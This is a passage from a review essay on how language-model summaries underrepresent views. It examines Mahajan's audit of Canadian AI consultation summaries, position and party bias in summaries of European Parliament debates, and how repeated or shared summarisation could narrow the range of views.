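|---|---|---|
| Responses audited | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Difference | −9.1% | −8.0% |

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Mahajan reports a probability below 0.001, which would mean that at most one of the 2,000 draws did worse than the official summary. But the published figures put each summary about 2.1 standard deviations below the average draw. If the draws followed a bell curve, about 35 of them would have done worse. A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, calculates how far the responses as a whole would have to move to match the summary as a whole. On this measure, the summary on trust was less than one standard deviation worse than the average draw, which could easily be chance.

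The random draws also have an advantage because they share the public's style, while the official summaries are written in the language of policy reports. Mahajan's methods include rescoring the summary after standardising its style, but the results section gives no figure for this. In what appears to be a later version of the study, the official summaries score better than random text of equal length, so the claim that they did worse than chance needs qualification.

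Two other findings do appear in both versions. Low coverage was concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight, and summaries made of excerpts from the responses achieved better coverage than the official ones. In the later version, Mahajan found that extractive summaries no longer than the official ones improved coverage both on average and for the worst-covered responses, including among responses not used to build the summaries. Some of that improvement may again come from style.

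### Who was poorly covered

The audit counts people as excluded if they fall more than one standard deviation below the average. This excludes 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust, close to the 16% expected from a bell curve. The education results also resemble a bell curve at other cutoffs. At half a standard deviation below the average, the cutoff excludes 31.8% of people, compared with 30.9% for a bell curve. At two standard deviations, it excludes 1.6%, compared with 2.3%.

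The differences between groups of responses are more informative than these overall rates. Mahajan used a program to group responses with similar embeddings, and a language model named each group based on its ten most typical responses. The table lists ten of the 16 groups.

| Subject | Group | People | Below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
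| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
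| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that critical groups were excluded at up to 90 times the rate of groups closer to mainstream policy. That figure compares the groups at the extremes. If we combine all the groups named for criticism, opposition, scepticism, distrust or rejection, about 34% of their members fell below the line for coverage on education and about 30% on trust, compared with about 8% of everyone else on each subject. Critics were still about four times as likely to be poorly covered.

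The gap did not divide all critics from all supporters, because two groups of sceptics were almost fully covered. One was sceptical about AI in education. The other was a group of 415 people who doubted whether AI can be trusted, and the published totals imply that at most ten of them fell below the coverage threshold. But half of the group that wanted transparency and regulation fell below it, even though the summary on trust opens with transparency and governance and also covers certification standards and independent audits. It is hard to see what most of these people would have found missing.

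A low similarity score can't prove that a summary left something out, and Mahajan treats it only as a reason to investigate. One example in the study is a response that AI "will destroy the teaching profession", which a summary might generalise to concerns about job displacement. The similarity would be only moderate, even though the point had survived in a much milder form.

The method also makes some difference in coverage between groups very likely. The program formed the groups from the same embeddings it used to measure coverage. Any six sentences would probably lie far from some groups, and those groups would score badly almost by definition. The important questions are which groups score badly and whether the text really omits their views.

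### What the text omits

The summaries themselves are better evidence than the scores. The education summary begins by saying that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise. It calls for AI education in schools and universities, a national AI literacy strategy and campaigns to "demystify" AI. Its last sentence lists job displacement, environmental harm and dependence on AI as concerns.

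The critics of educational technology had written about the exploitation of data, corporate control of the technology and the displacement of traditional teaching. The summary omits all of these points and the fact that some people opposed AI altogether. The two groups centred on criticism of educational technology and opposition to AI contained 22% of respondents, so a proportional summary would have given them more than one of its six sentences. One sentence reporting that some respondents opposed AI in schools, and why, would have corrected most of these omissions.

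The summary on trust does better. It reports that many people "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI", but presents this as a demand for strict regulation and penalties. This fairly describes people who want tougher rules, but not those who reject AI or doubt that anyone can hold technology companies to account. The two groups centred on those views made up 19% of respondents.

Mahajan also checked whether the summaries softened the language of the responses. For each subject, a language model examined 20 key phrases that appeared in both the responses and the summary. On education, it classified 15 as preserved and five as softened. On trust, it classified 15 as preserved, four as softened and one as made more general. The softened phrases mostly concerned urgency, opposition and risk. This fits the interpretation above, but it rests on nine phrases, and the reported reliability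 measures only how consistent the model's classifications were over five runs.

The same model compared each sentence on education with the responses closest to it. It rated four of the six sentences as milder than the responses, one as matching them and one as reversing them. According to the sentence rated as a reversal, respondents emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training. The closest respondents had wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training focused on AI, so this looks more like another case of softening. The model's judgements of the summary on trust varied too much between runs to be usable.

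The most quotable figures are the least useful, because they mainly measure the ordinary loss from shortening. Only 13.2% of the key phrases in the responses on education appeared in the summary, and 18.2% of those on trust, while 76.7% and 83.3% of the summaries' phrases came from the responses. Any short summary would produce this imbalance, though Mahajan argues that it is inconsistent with good-faith compression. The education responses contained 2,272 distinct phrases and the summary contained 30. If each of the 30 could match only one phrase, a perfect summary would retain 1.3%, so the matching must have been loose to reach 13.2%. The calculation also gives a phrase used by one person as much weight as one used by 500.

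### Short, unusual and assertive responses

Longer and more assertive responses tended to have higher coverage. The shortest fifth of responses scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, about a third of a standard deviation. Responses with more assertive words, such as "must" and "essential", scored 0.023 and 0.025 higher, respectively. These differences are small compared with the gap of 0.38 between the workforce-skills group and the critics of educational technology.

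Unusual responses, meaning those far from the centre of their own group, also had lower coverage scores. When Mahajan compared the most unusual 40% with the rest, the estimated difference was only 0.010 and 0.006. But in a regression that used the full scale, unusualness was the strongest predictor of coverage, which fell by 0.083 and 0.070 for each standard deviation increase.

The first set of estimates comes from a method meant to isolate cause and effect by comparing people who are alike in other respects. As described in the study, those respects include word count, even when the method is testing the effect of a short response. No short response has the same word count as a long one, so there is no suitable comparison. The estimates for unusual and assertive responses have the same problem, and it is safer to read all of them as correlations.

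Another problem with the measure of assertiveness is that its word list includes "critical", so a person who wrote about "critical thinking", a phrase in the summary on education, would seem to count as assertive. This can't explain the similar result on trust, but it shows that a measure of tone can easily measure the subject instead. An experiment that gave a model the same argument in short and long, or mild and forceful, versions would be much more convincing.

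Hedging, such as "perhaps" or "I think", was associated with slightly higher coverage on both subjects. This is weak evidence against the idea that models overlook hesitant people. The higher scores for assertive wording contradict Mahajan's statement in the study's discussion that people who use direct rather than hedged language get lower coverage.

Of the 2,392 people who answered on both subjects, 154 fell below the line on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that exclusion depends partly on how a person writes. It could equally depend on what they think, because someone who opposes AI in schools will probably also distrust the companies that sell it. Since nearly all the same people appear in both halves of the audit, the second half does not independently confirm the first.

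### Models, staff and questions

The evidence can't establish Mahajan's claim that the gaps come from the way language models summarise. Staff reviewed the models' work and wrote the final text, and there is no summary by people alone for comparison. An opinion article, BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, argues that ISED's method would face severe scrutiny in scientific peer review. Publishing the system's unedited summaries would at least show what the staff changed.

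ISED's questions may also have contributed to the omissions. It asked how to build public trust in AI and which skills a digital economy requires. Someone who replies that schools should not use AI rejects the premise of those questions, and even an official summarising by hand might well leave that reply out. One sentence in the education summary, on equitable access, had no close match among the responses, and Mahajan calls it an editorial addition. It may have come more from the consultation itself, since ISED had asked how to ensure equitable access to AI literacy.

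Other views may never have reached the models. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, describes controversy over the one-month deadline, which the government did not extend for the public. Days after the deadline, campaigners and academics protested in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). If any of them declined to take part, comparing the summary with the responses would not reveal their absence.

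### The audit tool

Mahajan released the method as an open-source program called the Co-creation Provenance Lab. ISED could have tried it on its next AI consultation, for which *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) invited responses between 23 July and 23 September 2026. An official would upload the responses and a draft summary. The program would score each response, show which groups were poorly covered, list the concepts missing from the draft and link each claim in the draft to the responses closest to it. The official would read the worst-covered responses, decide whether a real view was missing, revise the draft and run the program again. The program can also produce a certificate to publish with the report, and a page where each participant can check whether the summary represents them.

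This would be a quick way to find responses that deserve a second look. In the Canadian case, it would have ranked the educational technology critics' responses near the top. But the study audits finished summaries, so there is no evidence yet on whether officials write better summaries with the program's help.

The exclusion rate can hide an improvement between drafts because its cutoff moves with the average. If a revision raised everyone's coverage by the same amount, just as many people would fall below the cutoff. An official could avoid this by keeping the first draft's cutoff. A person would still have to check that each new sentence reports the right position, because embeddings often fail to distinguish support from opposition. Adding "respondents welcomed educational technology" to the draft, for example, might improve the critics' coverage scores.

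The pages for individual participants are the least reliable part. Mahajan repeated the audit with two other embedding models, and the same groups did badly each time. Each of these models agreed with the original on whether a given person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases, but most of that agreement is about people both models count as included. If each model excludes about 16% of people, only 57% to 72% of the people excluded under one model are also excluded under the other. A participant whose page lists them as excluded might therefore count as included under another embedding model.

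## How speaking order, language and party affect debate summaries

The Canadian summaries named no respondents, so a view could appear in them even if the model drew it from only one of the people who held it. A summary of a parliamentary debate, however, has to report who said what. If it leaves out one member's speech, a colleague's similar speech doesn't make up for it, because voters may want to know what their own representative said. The order of speeches may also matter, because language models don't use every part of a long text equally.

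### Why models neglect the middle

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the model's representation of every word by mixing in information from other words, but a rule called causal masking limits these to earlier words. The first word can therefore influence every later word directly, and in the next layer it can also influence them indirectly, through the words between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this inherently favours the start of the text.

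Two other features favour the end of the text. Residual connections carry each word's existing representation forward into the next layer, so the last words keep much of their own information. Many models also have positional encodings, which record where words stand and tend to give more weight to recent ones. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that these effects together often produce a U-shape, with the least influence in the middle.

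For example, suppose a text has four words, and each layer of the model replaces each word's representation with the average of its own and those of all the words before it. After one layer, the last word's representation contains a quarter of each word. After two layers, it contains 52% of the first word and only 6% of the last, because the second, third and fourth words all took in some of the first word in the first layer. If each word instead keeps half of its previous representation in every layer and takes the other half from the average, the shares after two layers are 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%, in word order, and the third word has the least influence.

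Using the same simplification, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) proves that the U-shape exists before any training. The proof leaves open whether training can overcome it. Tuning may already help a little. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found a stronger position bias in the base versions of two Llama 2 models than in their chat-tuned versions.

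In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), people checked 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI system and found that 29.7% missed at least one turn, usually one from the middle. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized sets of three articles on abortion in all six possible orders. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the summaries were 0.02 to 0.04 closer to an article when it came first than when it came second or third, and those two positions scored equally. The effect is small, and two other measures showed no significant difference.

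People seem less prone than language models to favour what comes first. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024), every model drew most on the first document, and relied on it more than the people who wrote the comparison summaries did.

### Scoring one speaker at a time

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) first posted *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, a study of European Parliament debates, in July 2025 and later revised it with newer models. The current version covers 50 debates containing 1,242 speeches. It tests five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarised every debate eight times, using different methods and either the original speeches or the Parliament's English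 translations, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

The paper explains its scoring with three speakers called John, Paul and Ringo. Suppose John supports banning a pesticide, Paul opposes the ban and Ringo wants compensation for farmers. The summary reads, "John supported the ban, while Paul called for compensation." Comparing the whole summary with the whole debate would show that it includes two of the three points, but not that it attributes Ringo's point to Paul.

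Cunningham and colleagues instead give the summary to a second model and have it reconstruct what each person said. They then compare each reconstruction with that person's speech. John's reconstruction would match well, but Paul's would match badly because it contains Ringo's proposal. Ringo's would be empty and score zero. The average score therefore falls when a summary omits a speaker or credits a point to the wrong one.

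The comparison uses BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of a speech's content survived. The choice of second model seems to matter little. In the first version of the study, four models reconstructed the same 147 speeches, and the correlation between any two models' scores was at least 0.74.

Like other similarity scores, BERTScore can miss a reversed position, for example when a summary says that Paul supported a ban he opposed. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), notes that existing automatic measures correlate poorly with human judgements of faithfulness. It proposes checking whether a summary preserves the arguments for and against each proposal.

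### Who benefits from the order

The table gives the scores implied by the study's statistical model for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate, when the summarising model receives the speeches as one long text.

| Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
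| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Both Claude models strongly favoured early speakers. The two small models favoured late ones, though they represented everybody badly. Speaking order had the smallest effect on GPT-5's summaries, relative to its overall score, and they represented middle speakers better than Haiku 4.5's summaries represented opening speakers. For a member who speaks halfway through a debate, the choice of model therefore matters more than anything else the study measured.

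All five models summarised the same debates, so the content can't explain why the drop from start to middle was 0.29 for Sonnet 4 and 0.08 for GPT-5. Nor can it easily explain why some models favoured the start and others the end. Some advantage for early speakers may still be reasonable, because people who open a debate often introduce the proposal and later speakers may repeat them.

### Less common languages

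Members of the European Parliament speak in many languages, some of which have far less training text than English. Cunningham and colleagues grouped the languages by how much text exists in each. In every model, speakers of languages with less text got lower scores, although the differences were smaller than those due to speaking order.

The disadvantage appeared whether the model read the original speeches or the Parliament's official English translations, although the researchers had expected the method of translation to matter. They suggest that the official translations may lose information because the Parliament often translates a speech first into a more common language and then from that into English.

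The scoring may also create part of the gap. It uses a model to compare an English reconstruction with a speech in its original language. If that model handles Maltese poorly, for example, even a perfect summary of a Maltese speech might get a low score. The researchers acknowledge that such models have limits and that their data included few speeches in the least common languages. Having bilingual people rate a sample would show how much of the gap is real.

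For speeches in the middle of a debate, the language gap was clear in the Claude models but undetectable in Phi-4 and Gemma 3. The lack of a detectable gap doesn't make these small models fairer, because they represented the middle of the debate so badly that one language could hardly do worse than another.

### Left-of-centre parties

The researchers compared parties by estimating how well each model would represent a member of each political group who spoke in the middle of a debate. This keeps a party from seeming well represented just because its members tend to speak early. All the Claude models represented left-of-centre groups better than others, and so did Phi-4 once a different method had reduced the effect of speaking order on its summaries.

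The paper shows the party gaps only in charts, so their direction is clearer than their exact size. In the first version, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, The Left did best, and the contrast was sharpest with the far-right group Identity and Democracy.

The researchers then split the score into recall and precision. Recall measures how much of a speech reached the summary, and precision measures how much of what the summary attributed to a speaker was in the speech. Left-of-centre groups had higher recall in the Claude summaries, so their advantage came from having more of what they said included. Precision is harder to interpret, because the researchers gave a perfect score to any speaker the summary left out. This is logical, since a summary can't misreport someone it never mentions, but it makes neglected parties look accurately reported.

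The study doesn't establish why this happens. Its conclusion points to training data, and political bias in the models is a plausible cause. But left-of-centre members might also make more specific proposals, which are easier to summarise. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by swapping the party labels on the same speeches, as Kim and colleagues did with occupations.

News summaries show a similar lean. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025), several well-known models leaned towards the Democrats when they summarised 20,344 articles on disputed issues in US politics. The largest gaps, by the study's measure, were 9.49% on gun control and 6.14% on healthcare.

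### An instruction and a change of method

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". Cunningham and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to order bias. Khan and colleagues similarly had little success when they told models not to favour any news source.

The first version of the study gives more detail on the instruction's effect. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the published coefficients imply that it made the imbalance worse, raising the score of the earliest speakers from 0.33 to 0.37 and leaving middle speakers at 0.21. It had little effect on the two small models. It worked better with GPT-4.1, where the score for middle speakers rose from 0.20 to 0.29, nearly level with the earliest speakers, though late speakers remained behind at 0.22. GPT-4.1's summaries also became slightly longer, which may account for some of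 the gain. The instruction might therefore help with some models, but it is not reliable enough to use without checking.

Summarising in stages worked better. The model first summarises each speech separately under set headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, their argument and their proposal. It then summarises the material under each heading across all the speeches, and combines the results. This changed Sonnet 4's scores as follows:

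| Method | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long text | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| In stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The gap between the start and the middle fell from 0.29 to 0.12. Middle and late speakers gained, but early speakers lost almost as much as the middle gained. A parliament would probably accept that trade-off. The trade-off was worse with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the figure for early speakers fell from 0.33 to 0.26 and the middle did not improve. GPT-4.1 did better. Its figure for the middle rose from 0.20 to 0.27 with no loss for early speakers, even though its summaries became shorter.

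In the first version, every method began by summarising each speech separately, but the order effects persisted when the model then received all the summaries in one list. Sorting the same material under the headings, without summarising each heading separately, had a weaker and less certain effect. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra round of summarising, perhaps because it gives the model less text to handle at once.

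Summarising a debate of 25 speeches in stages takes about 30 calls to the model: one for each speech, one for each of the four headings and one for the final summary. Each stage can also lose details, as with the repeated merging of themes in the water consultation.

It also did little to reduce the language and party gaps. The language gap remained, except that Haiku 4.5 may have improved on moderately common languages. The party gap remained in the Claude models and became visible in Phi-4 for the first time. When given one long text, Phi-4 had left out so many speakers that the researchers couldn't tell whether it favoured any party. Anyone who corrects for speaking order should therefore recheck for party bias.

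### Why order may matter less for short opinions

By contrast, the deliberation study described earlier, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, found no consistent effect of input order. This result appears in an appendix to the later version, whereas an earlier abstract had warned that input order biased the models. The researchers had GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-30B summarise 500 or 1,000 short comments on each of two questions, then plotted how well the summaries represented people at each place in the list. The scores fluctuated without clearly rising or falling overall. This doesn't quite rule out a U-shaped pattern, in which scores fall and then rise.

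Part of the conflict may come from the choice of models, since GPT-5 also had fairly small order effects in the parliamentary study. The rest may come from repetition and scoring, though this is conjecture. The deliberation study scores whether a summary reflects a person's view, even if the model took that view from someone else's comment. Suppose a model ignored all but 100 of 1,000 shuffled comments. A view that 5% of people hold would still have a 99% chance of appearing among those 100, so people whose comments were ignored would seem well represented. In the parliamentary study, a member's score doesn't improve when a colleague makes the same point, because the summary has to credit the point to the right member.

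Some older evidence fits this explanation. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) found no notable position bias in models' summaries when researchers shuffled posts from different social groups. But Ma, describing the same research, reports that summaries could favour whichever group came first when tweets were grouped by dialect. Shuffling spreads each group across the whole input, so neglecting one part of it affects every group about equally.

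If the conjecture is right, shuffling protects common views but not a view that only one person holds. If that person's comment is among the 900 the model ignores, the summary will omit the view. Researchers could test this by placing a unique opinion at different points in the list and checking whether it appears in the summary.

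## What repeated and shared use does to the range of views

The findings so far concern single summaries, and many of the effects are small. These effects would matter more if they built up over time. Somebody may summarise a summary, thousands of people may read the same one, and some of them may then write the comments that the next model summarises.

### Three processes

In repeated summarising, one summary becomes the source for another. For example, a newspaper's AI tool may condense an official's summary of the letters about the street closure, and a search engine may then condense the newspaper's article. A view left out of one summary will also be missing from any summary based on it.

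Many people read summaries from the same few models, so they miss the same things even when each text is summarised only once. Suppose a summary of the street letters has a 44% chance of leaving out the opponents, as five letters drawn at random would. If 1,000 people each use a different system, and the systems' omissions are unrelated, about 560 people will learn that somebody opposes the closure. If they all read one summary, the average number who learn this is the same, but there is a 44% chance that nobody will. If they share three unrelated summaries, that chance falls to 9%. Real systems' omissions are more closely related than this example assumes. In the deliberation study, for example, all 18 models had nearly the same difficulty with unusual opinions.

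Feedback occurs when summaries influence what people write next. If a summary of the first letters mentions only noise, later writers may concentrate on noise too. The next summary could then describe their letters accurately and still repeat the first summary's omissions.

These processes are easy to confuse with model collapse, which happens when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Over several generations, the models tend to lose the ability to produce the rarest material. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) links this to distillation, which is training one model to imitate another. Repeatedly training a model to imitate itself can improve it, but also gradually narrows what it has learned.

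Repeated summarising, shared reliance and feedback don't change the model, so it could still report a rare view if somebody gave it the original letters. Going back to the originals can therefore undo the losses from repeated summarising, but it would not repair a collapsed model.

### A toy model of repeated summarising

This example is illustrative and not based on data. Suppose each round of summarising the street letters (60% in favour, 25% conditional, 15% opposed) raises every view's share to the power 1.5, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the first round, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 become 0.465, 0.125 and 0.058. Dividing each by their total, 0.648, gives 72%, 19% and 9%.

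| Round | In favour | Conditional | Opposed | Effective number of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 60% | 25% | 15% | 2.55 |
| 1 | 72% | 19% | 9% | 2.16 |
| 2 | 84% | 12% | 4% | 1.68 |
| 3 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 1.28 |

Supporters outnumber opponents by 4 to 1 in the letters, 8 to 1 after one round, 23 to 1 after two and 108 to 1 after three. The same rule applies in every round, but it changes the ratio more each time because each round starts from a more lopsided mix.

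With a power of 1, this drift doesn't occur, but the ordinary loss from shortening still accumulates because a view that drops out can't come back. Suppose the first summary consists of five letters drawn at random, and each later one consists of five points drawn at random from the one before, with repeats allowed. The opponents have disappeared in 44% of cases after one round, 58% after two and 66% after three, although their average share across all cases stays at 15%. With a power below 1, small views gain share. A power of 0.5 turns 60/25/15 into 47/30/23 in one round, and a summary that mentions every view tends to have a similar effect.

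Researchers could estimate the power for a real model by comparing the shares in its summaries with those in the input. If a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 8 to 1, the power is ln 8 / ln 4, which is 1.5. The main experiments on chains of models did not measure this power.

### What happens to a text that models keep rewriting

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that psychologists have used since the 1930s to study how stories change as people retell them. A model rewrites a human-written text, another copy of the model rewrites the result, and so on for 50 rounds. The researchers ran these chains with six models and 20 starting texts, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. After each round, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

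They were looking for attractors, which are values that texts drift towards wherever they start. To find them, they fitted a line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same value. If *s* is 1, the differences between texts remain. Suppose *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4. A text that starts at 0.9 then ends at 0.66, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.34. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.32, and both texts move towards the attractor, 0.5.

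Texts often had significantly different properties after many rounds than after one, so testing a single rewrite can fail to show where a chain will end up. Toxicity had stronger attractors (levels that texts drift towards over repeated rounds) than length did, and open-ended instructions produced a stronger drift than restrictive ones. Summarising is closer to rephrasing than to invention, so its attractors may be fairly weak, though unlike rephrasing it also requires leaving things out.

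Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured factual accuracy instead. They had two small models translate 450 short texts from English into another language and back, 100 times. A stronger model then checked how many of the facts in each version agreed with the original. On news articles, accuracy fell roughly five times as fast when the other language was Thai as when it was French. In the most complicated chain, each round passed through four other languages, and after ten rounds, or 50 translations, about 5% of the facts still agreed with the original.

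One article originally described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After two rounds of translation into Thai and back, the story was almost intact. After ten, a bus was fined, and after 100, a small car was compensated. Real summaries rarely go through more than a few rounds, so the early rounds are the most relevant.

Rephrasing in English also reduced accuracy over 100 rounds. Stricter instructions helped, and so did lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of almost zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. The models were small and are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

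Both projects followed single texts rather than collections of opinions, so neither measured the loss of minority views. A chain of summaries can garble a story without favouring anyone, and it can also drop the opponents' views while keeping every remaining sentence accurate. To test for this loss, researchers would need to start with a set of letters in which the proportion of each view is known, summarise the summaries for three or four rounds, and count the views after each round.

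### Choosing posts and summarising them on Weibo

Repeated summarising, shared reliance and feedback all start from any imbalance in the first summary. In *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured where one such imbalance arose and then looked for feedback. They studied Weibo, a leading Chinese social media platform that introduced AI summaries for some trending hashtags in 2024. The system chooses a few posts and then writes a summary from them. Liu and Zhang collected 2,421 summaries, the 22,172 posts behind them and all 644,485 posts under the same hashtags, then used a language model to score the mood of each text, typically from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

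| Text | Average mood |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts the system chose | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 1.04 |

Choosing the posts accounts for only 0.06 of the total shift of 0.65, and writing the summary accounts for the other 0.59.

The evidence on the choice of posts is also weak. Liu and Zhang report that the chosen posts differed significantly from all posts for 1,939 of the 2,421 hashtags. But each test compared an average of 266 posts with the median of about nine chosen posts, and treated that median as exact. Nine posts picked at random would often differ significantly on such a test. The average difference of 0.06 is better evidence, because random differences should largely cancel out across so many hashtags, but it is small and has no published margin of error.

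The shift in the writing step is too large and consistent to be chance. Some of it may come from style, since a smooth paragraph might score higher than blunt posts expressing the same opinions. The study had no summaries written by people for comparison. Liu and Zhang also point out that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online, so other countries' platforms may not show the same pattern.

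They noticed that the system tended to choose posts from accounts with many followers or from verified institutions. If this informal observation is right, the first step favours prominent accounts, and the summaries may sound positive partly because of whose posts they draw on. But a positive mood isn't the same as a dominant opinion, since supporters and opponents of a policy can both write cheerfully.

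Liu and Zhang tested for feedback by comparing 2,209 hashtags that had summaries with 2,728 that had none, before and after each hashtag last appeared on Weibo's list of trending searches. If summaries spread their mood, later posts should have become more positive under hashtags with positive summaries and more negative under those with negative ones, relative to hashtags without summaries. Liu and Zhang found no significant effect of either kind. The estimates were −0.041 for positive summaries and 0.013 for negative ones, both in the opposite direction to feedback. The margins of error make a rise of more than about 0.04 or a fall of more than about 0.10 unlikely.

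This is a fairly precise result for the feature as Weibo first offered it, but many users may never have read a summary. To read one, they had to tap the hashtag, scroll down to a folded box and tap again, and the feature worked only in the mobile app. The result also concerns average mood, and posts could become more alike without becoming more cheerful.

### Whether people repeat what they read

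Experiments that show people an AI summary do find effects on their opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers showed people search results on four publicly debated topics. Some people also saw an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and they reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary. The effect on attitudes was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that people also changed their product ratings in the direction of the AI summary they had just read.

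Feedback also requires people to write differently after seeing summaries. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments that were more similar to the summaries, but they took less part in the discussions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Time-Synchronized AI-Generated Video Summaries on In-Consumption Engagement* (Pan, Wang and Li, 2026) examines Bilibili, a Chinese video platform where viewers post comments while they watch. It found that AI summaries made these comments more numerous and more similar.

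Comments can become more similar without containing fewer views. Someone who writes "the summary is wrong about parking" repeats some of the summary's words while disagreeing with it. People who discuss the same three points may also disagree more usefully than people who each raise a different one. Researchers would have to count the distinct positions in the comments to detect whether the range of views had narrowed.

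Research on shopping sites comes closer to doing this. According to Liu and Zhang, a study by Alavi and Nozari found that product reviews covered a narrower range of topics after a site introduced AI summaries. A study by Su and colleagues found that reviews became richer in content. Both findings could be true, because each review can contain more while the reviews as a group cover fewer topics.

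*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports this kind of narrowing among people who wrote essays with an AI assistant whose suggestions leaned towards one side of the question. Compared with essays written without the assistant, theirs covered a narrower range of topics, which leaned, imperfectly, in the same direction as the suggestions. A suggestion that appears while someone is writing probably influences them more than a summary they read beforehand, so this result is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of summaries.

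One experiment suggests a drawback to printing a count beside each view. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions with different kinds of AI summary. Displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed made people conform more. An official reading the results of a finished consultation still needs the count, but showing it to people who are about to comment may make their comments less independent.

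### The argument for knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson introduced the term "knowledge collapse" for the narrowing that might follow if most of what people read came to them through AI systems. *Doom Researching* (2026) sets out the argument in steps, combining shared reliance, feedback and model collapse. Language models tend to produce text near the centre of what they learned in training. As more people use them, these central ideas become most of what people encounter. People's own writing then moves towards the centre, developers train new models on that writing, and the centre narrows further.

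*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that asking a chatbot is becoming easier than going to a library, so people may stop using the alternatives even though these still exist. It also argues that if a few models distribute most knowledge, the companies behind them gain influence over which subjects the public thinks about.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) shows how answers could narrow without any retraining. In its simulations, a model's answers collapsed when the documents it retrieved were its own. A model's output can also return to it through a person's writing. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and bases an article on its list, a later search may retrieve the article and feed the list back to the model. Software that detects AI-written text would not help, because a person wrote the article.

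The same paper concedes that journalists who all rely on Google's top results create a similar loop without AI, though AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce. The argument therefore depends on showing that AI narrows knowledge more than search engines and newspapers already do.

The outcome also depends heavily on how many people keep thinking and writing independently. Suppose that in each round of the toy model, some people repeat the views in the latest summary, in the same proportions, while everyone else gives an independent opinion, split 60/25/15 as before. The opponents' share settles at about 14% if a tenth of people copy the summary, and at about 10% if half do. Independent opinion prevents a collapse in this model, but the smaller view's share stays below its original 15%.

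Another simulation suggests that checking matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying others saves effort but need not make a population better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. Adding an AI system that followed the population's average did not remove the paradox, but letting people learn for themselves whenever the AI's answer failed did. A reader who goes back to the sources after a doubtful summary is doing much the same thing, although the simulation is about how well people do, not how many views they hold.

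### Are models' claims becoming less varied?

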